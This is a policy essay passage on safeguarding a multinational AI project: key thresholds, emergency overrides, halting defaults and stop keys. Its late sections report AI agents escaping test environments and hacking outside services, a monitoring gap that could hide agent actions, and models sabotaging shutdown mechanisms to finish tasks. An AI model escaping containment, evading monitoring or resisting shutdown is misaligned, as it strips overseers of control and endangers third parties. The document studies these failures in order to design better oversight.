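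Rules for reporting misuse didn't work well either. Sixteen of the organisations had found possible misuse, and the law required them to tell both the regulator and the agency that runs the system. Six said they had told the agency, and five said they had told the regulator. The agency had asked for a written explanation of every emergency access in the period ANAO examined. Some organisations never replied, and some replies suggested a breach of the law, but the agency had not reported any of these cases to the regulator.

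Nine governments could review every use much more easily, since they would check a few dozen licences a year instead of thousands of patient records. The Norwegian problem could still arise if the ordinary procedure were too slow for ordinary work. The founders can estimate how often they should need the override. If each founder is independently absent 5 per cent of the time, too few will be present for a six-of-nine vote in 0.064 per cent of attempts. If they sign one licence a week, that is about once in thirty years.

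A war or a damaged cable might cause several overrides close together. But if the founders used an override two or three times a year in normal conditions, absences would be unlikely to explain it. Either some founders would be using it to get round refusals, or the normal procedure would be too slow for urgent repairs. If the procedure were too slow, they should change it, as the thesis advises.

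### Eight zeros

Operators can also defeat a lock without anyone declaring an emergency, by setting it so that it never delays them. Bruce Blair, the expert who dismissed the coded locks on cruise missiles in Ukraine, claimed that this had happened with America's Minuteman nuclear missiles.

Blair (2004), a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missiles, had installed the locks the government wanted but set the code to 00000000. As part of the launch checklist, crews had to make sure that nobody had dialled in any other digits. By his account, SAC worried less about an unauthorised launch than about the locks delaying an authorised one. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had ordered the locks in the 1960s, thought they were working until Blair told him otherwise in 2004, and he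 replied that he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

The Air Force denied the claim after the House Armed Services Committee asked about it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), relaying a report in Foreign Policy, quotes the military as saying that a code of eight zeros had never enabled a Minuteman. Enabling a missile makes it ready to accept a launch command.

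Blair (2015) replied by quoting the Air Force's own documents. A technical manual dated June 1973 gives the normal setting of the eight code switches as 00000000, and its launch checklist has no step for entering a code. A crew member turns a switch to "enable". The version dated March 1978 gives a different normal setting and adds a step in which the crew enters an unlock code. Blair also quotes SAC's official history for 1977, which describes a programme called Rivet Save. SAC wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep on duty, and to make that safe it planned to remove the enabling code from the launch centres. The crew would instead receive the code in the launch order.

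If Blair quotes the history accurately, he is right on the most important point, which is that before 1977 the lock did not make crews wait for permission from higher command, because the launch centres already had whatever they needed to enable the missiles. Two people still had to turn their launch keys, but both were in the same underground room.

It is less certain that the code was all zeros, because the 1973 manual also mentions a "secure code" that became available to the launch equipment when the crew turned the switch. The zeros may have been only the resting position of the dials, with the real code stored inside the panel. In that case the Air Force's denial would be literally true, but the crew would still have needed nothing from outside.

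Blair's explanation of SAC's motive has less support than his account of the equipment. None of the passages he quotes explains why SAC had left the code with the crews, and he was a party to the dispute. His emphasis also changed between 2004, when he mentioned the activation of the locks directly after describing his warnings about terrorists, and 2015, when he attributed it to SAC's wish to save money on crews. Nuclear Companion, an enthusiasts' website, independently describes Rivet Save as a change that cut crew numbers by a third and let one member rest. Nobody seems to dispute the later arrangement. Air Force Global Strike Command, which now runs the missiles, says the codes come from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command.

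The five governments that founded an AI project might sign blank emergency approvals in advance and leave them with the operator to save time in a crisis. The override would still formally require five signatures, but the operator could use it alone. The chips can prevent this by generating a random number at the start of each emergency and accepting only signed approvals that include it. The governments can't sign such an approval in advance because they don't yet know the number.

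### Encryption that opens once

Some cryptographers have tried to design emergency access that leaves evidence nobody can hide. *Break-glass Encryption* (Scafuro, 2019) describes a scheme for someone who stores encrypted files with a cloud company and then loses the key. The company can help her open each file once. If it opens one without her permission, she can detect this and prove it to others.

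Scafuro explains why simpler schemes fail. If the owner leaves her key with a friend, the friend and the company can together read everything without leaving a trace. Dividing the key among a group has the same flaw, because the group can meet and decrypt without the owner noticing. The six-of-nine lock shares this flaw. If six founders obtained a copy of the encrypted weights, they could decrypt it in private, and the cryptography would not reveal this to the other three.

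Her solution uses a small sealed device, called a token, which the owner prepares and sends to the company:

1. The owner loads the token with her encryption key and registers a public address for alerts.
2. When someone asks the company to open a file, it sends an alert to that address and waits. The owner can approve or refuse with a separate key. If nobody answers in time, silence counts as permission, much as it does with a Paralysis Proof.
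3. The company signs a request and gives it to the token with the encrypted file and a public key supplied by the person asking. The token returns the contents in a form that only that person can read, so the company learns nothing.
4. The token also produces a new encrypted copy of the file, with a mark that records the opening and the company's signed request. It won't open a marked copy again.

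The token doesn't check whether the owner gave permission, so a dishonest company can supply its own public key and read the file. But the next time the owner downloads that file, she finds the mark, and she can use the company's signature on a request she never approved as proof.

The company might try to hide the mark by sending the owner an old copy of the file. To prevent this, Scafuro requires the company to run every file through the token at regular intervals, and the token encrypts it again with the current time. If the owner receives a file with an old time on it, she treats that as cheating. The token won't update a file that has missed an update. It also records which files the company has opened recently, so the company can't open a file and then update an unmarked copy.

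The scheme needs no trusted person or organisation, but it relies on the token. It must be impossible to extract the key from the token, and Scafuro does not consider attacks that deduce secrets from signals such as a device's power use. The owner and the company must also agree on the time and have a way to prove that nobody answered the alert. A public ledger can provide that proof, but if they use email instead, they have to trust the email provider. Scafuro describes her construction as impractical and presents it only to show that such a scheme is possible.

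The company can also refuse to return the files, which leaves the owner with no cryptographic proof. Scafuro expects the owner to get a court order. A founder whose files were in an American data centre would find it harder to enforce one against the American government.

Even a token that worked perfectly would protect AI weights poorly, because it lets the company open each file once, and once is enough to steal the weights. If five founders misused the token, the other four would find the mark the next time they checked, but by then the five might have moved a readable copy to machines that the treaty doesn't cover.

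Scafuro mentions that an owner could limit how much of her data the company may ever open, for example to half. That makes sense for a collection of letters, but half of a model's weights wouldn't run. A limit would therefore protect the model but make the emergency release useless to the people who needed it.

Knowing would still help the other four, who could stop contributing to the next model or warn other countries that an uncontrolled copy existed. It would help them much more if the override had approved a one-week licence instead of a release, because they could challenge the next licence before the five had done much with the first.

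### Governments that break the rule openly

Detection deters a rule-breaker only if the expected loss is greater than the gain:

gain < chance of detection × loss if detected

Suppose a hospital employee would get 1 unit of satisfaction from reading a neighbour's file and would lose 100 by being dismissed. Any chance of detection above 1 per cent should stop her, so checking a few more log entries could be enough to deter her. A government that expects to gain 100 from a forbidden use of the AI system and lose 40 through sanctions and bad publicity will go ahead even if detection is certain.

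Scafuro's argument has the same limit. She relies on a well-known company's fear of losing its reputation and its other customers, and rules out using the scheme with a storage provider that has no reputation to protect. She also considers a government that orders the company to open citizens' files. A government that wants to spy secretly would avoid a method that leaves a mark, but one whose citizens already know about the surveillance has little reason to care about the mark.

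Public logs do little to restrain a government that doesn't mind publicity, just as the UN General Assembly's vote condemning the invasion of Ukraine didn't stop Russia. The other founders can still use a log to see whom to hold responsible, and it may restrain a smaller government that depends on their goodwill.

Penalties can increase what founders lose by misusing an override, but too few founders may be left to impose them. If five of the nine founders misuse an override together, a punishment that needs six votes would require the support of at least two offenders. Forethought's voting rules make this worse, because the United States could veto its own punishment and, if punishments were ordinary decisions, could penalise other founders on its own.

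Someone would also have to prove that the emergency was false. If the founders install a repair and no attack follows, the danger may have been imaginary or the repair may have worked. A severe penalty for guessing wrong would make honest governments hesitate in a real emergency. It would be fairer to punish violations that inspectors can check, such as withholding the emergency code from another founder or missing the deadline for a report. Even then, a rich government might treat a forfeited deposit as the price of using the override.

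Taking away a government's vote wouldn't disable its share of the decryption key either. The others would have to refresh their shares without it, which they could do if at least six of them agreed. With one founder excluded and the threshold still at six, any three of the remaining eight could block decryption, whereas before it would have taken four of the nine.

Limits that the chips enforce are more reliable because they don't depend on a later vote or on anyone being ashamed to break them. An emergency licence built to stop working after a week will stop even if a government refuses to give it up. Their main weakness is that a government that controls the data centre can try to physically tamper with the chips, and it may be willing to spend far more on this than an ordinary thief could.

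The founders could make the override keys expire too. Suppose each of the nine founders has one emergency signing key, separate from its ordinary keys, and the chips accept each emergency key only once. An override uses up five of them, and the remaining four aren't enough for another, so nobody can use the override again until six founders have approved new keys. The five who used it would need approval from at least one of the other four. This gives those four some influence over the next override without a panel having to decide whether the first emergency was genuine.

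The drawback is that a second genuine emergency might arrive before the founders had agreed on new keys. Giving each founder two keys would let them act twice in a row, but it would also let the same five governments do so in bad faith. The chips would need a permanent record of the keys they had already accepted. Otherwise the operator could restore a chip's memory to its state before the override and reuse the keys, much as Scafuro's company could send back an old file.

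After a release of the weights, replacing the keys would only protect encrypted copies that nobody needs any more.

Rehearsals mainly reduce confusion and neglect. Fewer than half of respondents to the Australian survey trained their staff in emergency access, which may help explain why so many used it when there was nothing to override. Practice would also let the founders assemble six signatures faster, so they would need the override less often.

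Rehearsals should also include requests that the lock should reject. Inspectors could arrive without notice and submit a harmless test licence with five valid signatures but no finding of an emergency. If the chips accepted it, the founders would know that their lock had stopped working, either through a fault or because someone had disabled it for convenience. McNamara could have learned from a similar test in the 1960s, on a Minuteman without a warhead, whether a crew needed a code from outside to launch.

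## When keys are missing, should the system halt, carry on or do less?

Suppose the founders' current licence runs out at midnight, and only five of the six signatures for the next one have arrived. The founders need to have decided in advance whether the chips will halt, carry on under the old licence, or keep running with fewer functions. The behaviour they choose is the system's *default state*.

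The choice arises only for a model that is already running, since the stored weights stay unreadable without six shares.

### Consent and surprise

The argument for halting is that nobody should run a jointly owned system without its owners' consent. If the chips carried on whenever signatures were missing, the system would keep running even if four founders refused to sign. A founder that wanted it to keep running would also have a reason to stop the others from signing, for example by cutting their communications. A halt is usually easier to undo than an unwanted run.

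The argument against halting is that a surprise shutdown can itself cause harm. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, give the example of a system driving a car or flying an aircraft, which could be extremely unsafe if it just stopped steering. They treat shutdown as a kind of *handoff*, the term in aviation and medicine for passing responsibility from one controller or doctor to another. A safe shutdown leaves things in a state that a person can take over. They compare a surprise shutdown to an employee leaving a critical job without warning. Colleagues can cover the work only if they have instructions written for people who know less about it.

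Engineers in other industries have the same problem. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, explains that suddenly stopping a chemical plant can cause the release its operators were trying to prevent, so they shut it down in a set order. On a railway, halting one train disrupts others across the network. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI systems "in a safe state", but as Perez points out, it doesn't define a safe state.

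If a hospital has used the model for two years to check drug doses, it may have retired its old software and reassigned the pharmacists who did the checking. It could go back to working without the model, but not at short notice. A model that serves hundreds of hospitals is even harder to replace. Critch and Krueger warn that a method for handing a car back to its driver might not work for air traffic control, where the people taking over also have to coordinate with each other.

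### A rule for halting

The founders can weigh these arguments with three quantities. Let q be the chance that the missing consent signals a real objection or a seizure, rather than a lost key or a broken cable. Let D be the harm of continuing if it does, and C the cost of halting. Carrying on has an expected cost of q times D, while halting costs C whatever the reason for the missing signature. The founders should therefore halt when

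q × D > C,

which is the same as q > C/D.

Suppose that halting a training run for a week costs $20 million in idle chips and lost time. Suppose also that another week of training would do $5 billion of harm if a government has seized the data centre, or if the founders who refused are right that the new model is dangerous. If q is the probability that either is true, the founders should halt when q is above $20 million/$5 billion, or 0.4 per cent.

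Suppose that halting a hospital service for a week costs $400 million in cancelled operations and worse care. The model has already run safely for a year, so even if the objection is sound, running it for another week would do only $500 million of harm. The founders should halt it only if q, the probability that the objection is sound, is above 80 per cent.

The table adds two more uses. In research use, the project's own scientists have the model write code and run experiments. Public deployment means selling access to businesses and individuals. All the figures are invented and are in millions of dollars for one week.

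| Use | Cost of halting (C) | Harm of continuing if the objection is real (D) | Halt if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 | 5,000 | 0.4% |
| Research use | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Public deployment | 300 | 1,500 | 20% |
| Hospital service | 400 | 500 | 80% |

Research use is closer to training than to public deployment because a capable model can help build its successor. Barnett and colleagues give uncontrolled automated AI research as one reason governments may need the power to restrict the running of finished models as well as the training of new ones.

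q depends partly on the threshold. Suppose that organised objections or seizures block 0.1 per cent of licences. Under the six-of-nine rule, accidental absences block another 0.064 per cent, so when signatures fall short, q is about 0.1/(0.1 + 0.064), or 61 per cent. That is high enough to halt everything in the table except the hospital service.

If all nine signatures were required, accidents would block 37 per cent of licences and q would be only about 0.27 per cent, or somewhat higher because lone refusals would also block licences. The founders would then be right to carry on even with the training run, because the missing signature would almost certainly be an accident. Requiring every key therefore gives the founders a reason to ignore the rule.

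They can also improve on these averages by asking why the signature is missing. If an ambassador confirms that a cable is down, q falls. Signed refusals from four founders raise q close to 100 per cent, unless the others have good reason to think the dispute is about tariffs. On these figures, a q that high would be enough to halt even the hospital service.

Defence services don't fit the rule well because their C depends on why the signature is missing. If an air defence network halts whenever signatures are missing, an enemy can cut four founders' cables just before attacking, when a halt would do the most harm. Carrying on would defeat that plan. But if a founder has seized the data centre and wants the model for its own forces, carrying on would let it use the model that way. The founders could limit both dangers by giving the defence network a narrow model, such as one that tracks missiles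 and does little else, and letting only that model carry on.

### Lowering the cost of a halt

The hospital's 80 per cent threshold assumes a halt without notice. If four weeks' notice let hospitals bring back staff and older software, a week's halt might cost $100 million instead of $400 million. The founders should then halt if q was above 20 per cent. Signing each licence two weeks early, as a defence against coercion, would already provide half of this notice.

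Critch and Krueger go further and treat the danger of a surprise shutdown as a general reason not to build AI systems whose sudden loss would do widespread harm. The founders could apply this by refusing to connect a hospital until it had worked for a day without the model. They would need to repeat the drill every year, because staff forget how to do work they no longer do.

### OpenAI's two pauses

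OpenAI halted parts of its own work twice in 2026. In July its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four services that OpenAI didn't name (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did next.

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly" and then decided about each workload separately. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued. According to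 OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental ones.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for the halt. For carrying on more carefully, it estimated that new monitoring systems, which check what the models are doing, use roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work they monitor. Five weeks of monitoring therefore use about as much computing power as is lost by leaving the same machines idle for one week. Monitoring for longer than that would use more computing power than a one-week halt would waste, but research would continue throughout, provided monitoring made that safe.

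OpenAI also adopted a rule that when its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. That makes sense when a pause does little harm and a breach could do a great deal, but 30 minutes would be far too short for a hospital service.

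In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. It resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them and barred the models from the internet before restarting.

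The founders' halts would probably last longer than OpenAI's. OpenAI could restart as soon as it was satisfied with its own repairs, but the founders would need six signatures, and some founders might wait for an outside check before signing. On 22 October two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times. One halt may not be enough, because the September escape came only about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its large run under stricter requirements.

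OpenAI's announcements describe pauses in research and internal work, not the withdrawal of products that people were already using. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company's October account of the new safeguards, distinguishes research settings from those in which customers use released models. The pauses are therefore evidence about the first two rows of the table, but little evidence about hospitals. When OpenAI moved workloads to its more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment research. The founders should do the same, because a government that refuses to sign until inspectors have repeated a test needs the model available for that test.

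A company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's delay of Astra could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks. Anthropic had earlier promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but withdrew that promise in February 2026. The founding members of the project Forethought proposes would have less to lose from a pause, because they agree not to train frontier models outside the project and so would all stop together. Forethought thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. Countries outside the project could still catch up during a pause.

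### Doing less

A deployed product is harder to halt, and the operator may have no way to halt only part of it. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a less restricted version that only selected organisations could use. An Axios headline cited by Perez put the company's notice at 90 minutes. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Perez, it restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a filter against the method of bypassing safeguards that had worried the government.

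Fable 5 already had another way to reduce service. Its filters sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model and didn't affect other requests. Using them, Anthropic might have complied with an order about those subjects without cutting off any users. Similarly, the founders can choose reduced service only if engineers have built and tested it before a signature goes missing.

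Reduced service costs C′ because users lose some functions, and it leaves a smaller possible harm, D′. Its expected cost is therefore C′ + q × D′. The table compares the three defaults when q is 10 per cent, again with invented figures in millions of dollars a week. The last column gives the expected cost of each default.

| Use | Reduced service | Halt | Carry on | Do less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
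| Training | Only small runs | 20 | 500 | 15 + 50 = 65 |
| Research use | Offline and monitored | 10 | 100 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Public deployment | Answers questions but can't act for users | 300 | 150 | 50 + 20 = 70 |
| Hospital service | No updates, and a doctor confirms each result | 400 | 50 | 40 + 5 = 45 |

On these figures, training should halt and everything else should do less. For the hospital service, doing less is better than halting even if the objection is certainly real, because the total is then 90 (40 + 50), compared with 400 for halting. Carrying on unchanged is better than doing less only if q is below about 9 per cent.

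These results depend on whether the reduced service removes the danger the objectors have in mind. If Japan refuses because the hospital model sometimes hides its mistakes, freezing the model preserves the fault. Doctors would catch some of those mistakes but probably not all. If they caught very few, the founders would again have to choose between halting and carrying on.

### Chips that run out of permission

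The chips that Aarne and Petrie describe could put such defaults into practice. A chip locks when its rules expire unless enough approvers, perhaps a majority, have extended them. The first rules might last only a month so that engineers can correct mistakes quickly. In a more advanced version, a chip whose rules have expired falls back to a restrictive *baseline ruleset* that permits limited computing, instead of locking completely.

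If five of the nine founders could extend an ordinary licence in this way, continuing would take five signatures instead of six. That would suit a hospital service, but for a training run it would let five founders overrule the other four for as long as they kept extending the licence. The treaty should therefore allow extensions for hospital services but not for training runs.

Aarne and Petrie also explain how approvers could abuse extensions. Suppose new evidence of danger persuades all of them to sign stricter rules. If a single signature is enough for an extension, one approver can secretly extend the old rules and keep using them in some of its own data centres, where the chips cannot detect that stricter rules exist.

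Requiring more signatures makes this harder, but it also makes it easier for a group to refuse extensions until its demands are met. The key shares involve the same tradeoff. If an extension takes five of nine signatures, either abuse requires five approvers, so the Five Eyes countries alone would be enough. A smaller group of approvers is more vulnerable. Aarne and Petrie point out that if there are three approvers and an extension takes two, any two can refuse it until the third meets their demands.

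They suggest two further remedies. The chips could refuse to return to an older set of rules, besides reporting which set they are running. Or each approver's signing key could sit inside a secure processor that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two sets of rules for the same period. They leave the details to further research.

Even without an extension, a state could wait to install the new rules until every other state had done so, and briefly be the only one able to break them. A short expiry period limits how long this can last.

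The baseline ruleset would make extensions less necessary. Under it, a chip could run any computation if its cluster was small enough and its network connection slow enough. It could also run jobs that the authorities had previously approved, such as answering questions with a model they had confirmed to be safe. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights, since it guarantees some computing that no later rule can take away. They suggest that these approvals might be irrevocable. That would protect a hospital from disputes it had no part in, but if inspectors later found a serious fault in the approved model, nobody could withdraw the approval. Two-year approvals would be a reasonable compromise.

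Such chips are a long way off. Aarne and Petrie expect that building a baseline ruleset into early versions will be very challenging. Barnett and colleagues use three grades of readiness, and they give the lowest to chips that enforce rules on their own use, meaning that no working prototypes exist. Chips that can run finished models but can't efficiently train new ones are a grade higher, meaning that they need significant effort. Hospitals might therefore get separate hardware sooner than chips that switch to a safe mode. But that hardware could still run a model that does AI research, so the operator would also have to control which models were loaded onto it.

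### Making a veto useless

The default also matters in voting. Forethought's voting rules would let the United States defeat any motion to end an American licence. But if the licence ends unless a motion to continue it passes, the American veto can't keep it in force.

The United Nations used this method for its sanctions on Iran. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted the sanctions through Resolution 2231. The United States and its European allies wanted to be able to restore them if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new sanctions resolution. Under a procedure known as *snapback*, any country in the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Russia couldn't veto their return, because restoring them didn't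 require a vote.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, five short of the nine needed. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone their return also got four votes, and the sanctions came back overnight on 27 September.

Russia and China rejected the result as legally invalid. UN sanctions are fully effective only if governments enforce them, so a state that disputes the procedure can weaken them by continuing to trade. When a chip's licence lapses, the restriction takes effect without governments having to enforce it.

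The procedure's drawback for the AI project is that it would let the United States end any other founder's licence. Any permanent member of the Council could have forced the sanctions to return by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted. If a challenged licence likewise lapsed unless the founders voted to continue it, the United States could no longer veto a motion to end a licence, but Forethought's voting rules would let it block a motion to continue one. The other founders can avoid both vetoes by giving each founder one vote and letting a challenged licence continue only if six agree. Ending a licence would then take at least four founders.

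The treaty must also specify who can start the thirty-day countdown. The United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. Most of the Security Council objected that it was no longer a participant, and the sanctions stayed lifted. A founder that has announced its withdrawal from the AI treaty, or lost its vote, might also claim the right to start the countdown. The thirty days would at least give hospitals time to prepare.

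### Stop keys

Waiting for a licence to expire can be too slow. If a model starts attacking other computers on the second day of a month-long licence, somebody needs a *stop key* to halt it immediately. Critch and Krueger leave open how many key holders should have to agree to a shutdown. They imagine that some systems would need everyone's consent, while others could be shut down on the order of any one owner.

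As with the kill switches, wrongful stops become much rarer if two founders must agree. If each of the nine founders has a 1 per cent chance a year of using its stop key wrongly, through a mistake, malice or coercion, the yearly chance of a wrongful stop is about 8.6 per cent when one founder is enough and 0.3 per cent when two are needed.

Requiring a second founder also makes it more likely that a necessary stop comes too late. Suppose each founder has a 30 per cent chance of recognising a real danger in time and being willing to act on it. The table assumes the founders act independently in both cases.

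| Founders needed to stop the system | Chance of a wrongful stop each year | Chance that a real danger isn't stopped in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 46% |

Requiring a second founder's key reduces the yearly chance of a wrongful stop by 8.3 percentage points but raises the chance of missing a danger by 15.6 points. If such a danger arises once in twenty years, the second key is worthwhile only when a wrongful stop does more than about 9 per cent as much harm as a missed danger (15.6/8.3 × 0.05).

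On the earlier figures, the loss from a week's halt in training is 0.4 per cent of the harm the halt might prevent, so one founder should be able to stop a training run. For the hospital service the figure is 80 per cent, so two founders should have to agree to a halt. Limiting one founder's halt to three days, as in the emergency override, would cut the hospital figure only to 34 per cent, which still favours requiring two founders. Single-founder stops also work only if the founders use them sparingly. Critch and Krueger caution that owners could shut down a shared system so often that it is no longer worth sharing.

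The 4 per cent in the table is probably too optimistic, because people who all see the same danger may each leave it to someone else. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026 and whose shirt tightened around his throat. Passengers went by for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Nine governments reading the same alarming report might behave similarly. They could reduce the risk by putting one founder on duty each week, in turn, and requiring it to decide within an hour.

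Other evidence suggests that missed stops deserve attention. Perez had two language models classify reports of harm involving AI, and in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, usually nobody had clear authority to intervene in cases of false information or economic harm, while the technical means were mostly missing in cases of physical harm or systems acting on their own. A treaty that hands out stop keys settles who has authority, but stopping a system also requires keys that work.

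A halt shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation. In experiments that Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs so that they could finish a task. Those situations were artificial, and in a more realistic benchmark the rate of resistance was about 16 per cent. A stop key that cuts the machines' network connections and cancels the model's passwords works whether or not the model resists. But it may come too late if the model has already copied itself elsewhere, a danger that Critch and Krueger raise.

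The machines also need to check who is ordering the stop. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Requiring an order signed by a founder's key device would prevent that kind of fraud, but not coercion of the person holding the device.

Critch and Krueger recommend that only highly secure and trustworthy institutions have access to a shutdown mechanism, and that others be able to revoke that access if they suspect abuse. But the power to revoke can also be abused. If six founders could cancel Canada's stop key immediately, they could do so as soon as Canada warned them about a model they wanted to keep running. A thirty-day delay before the cancellation took effect would give Canada time to use the key once more.
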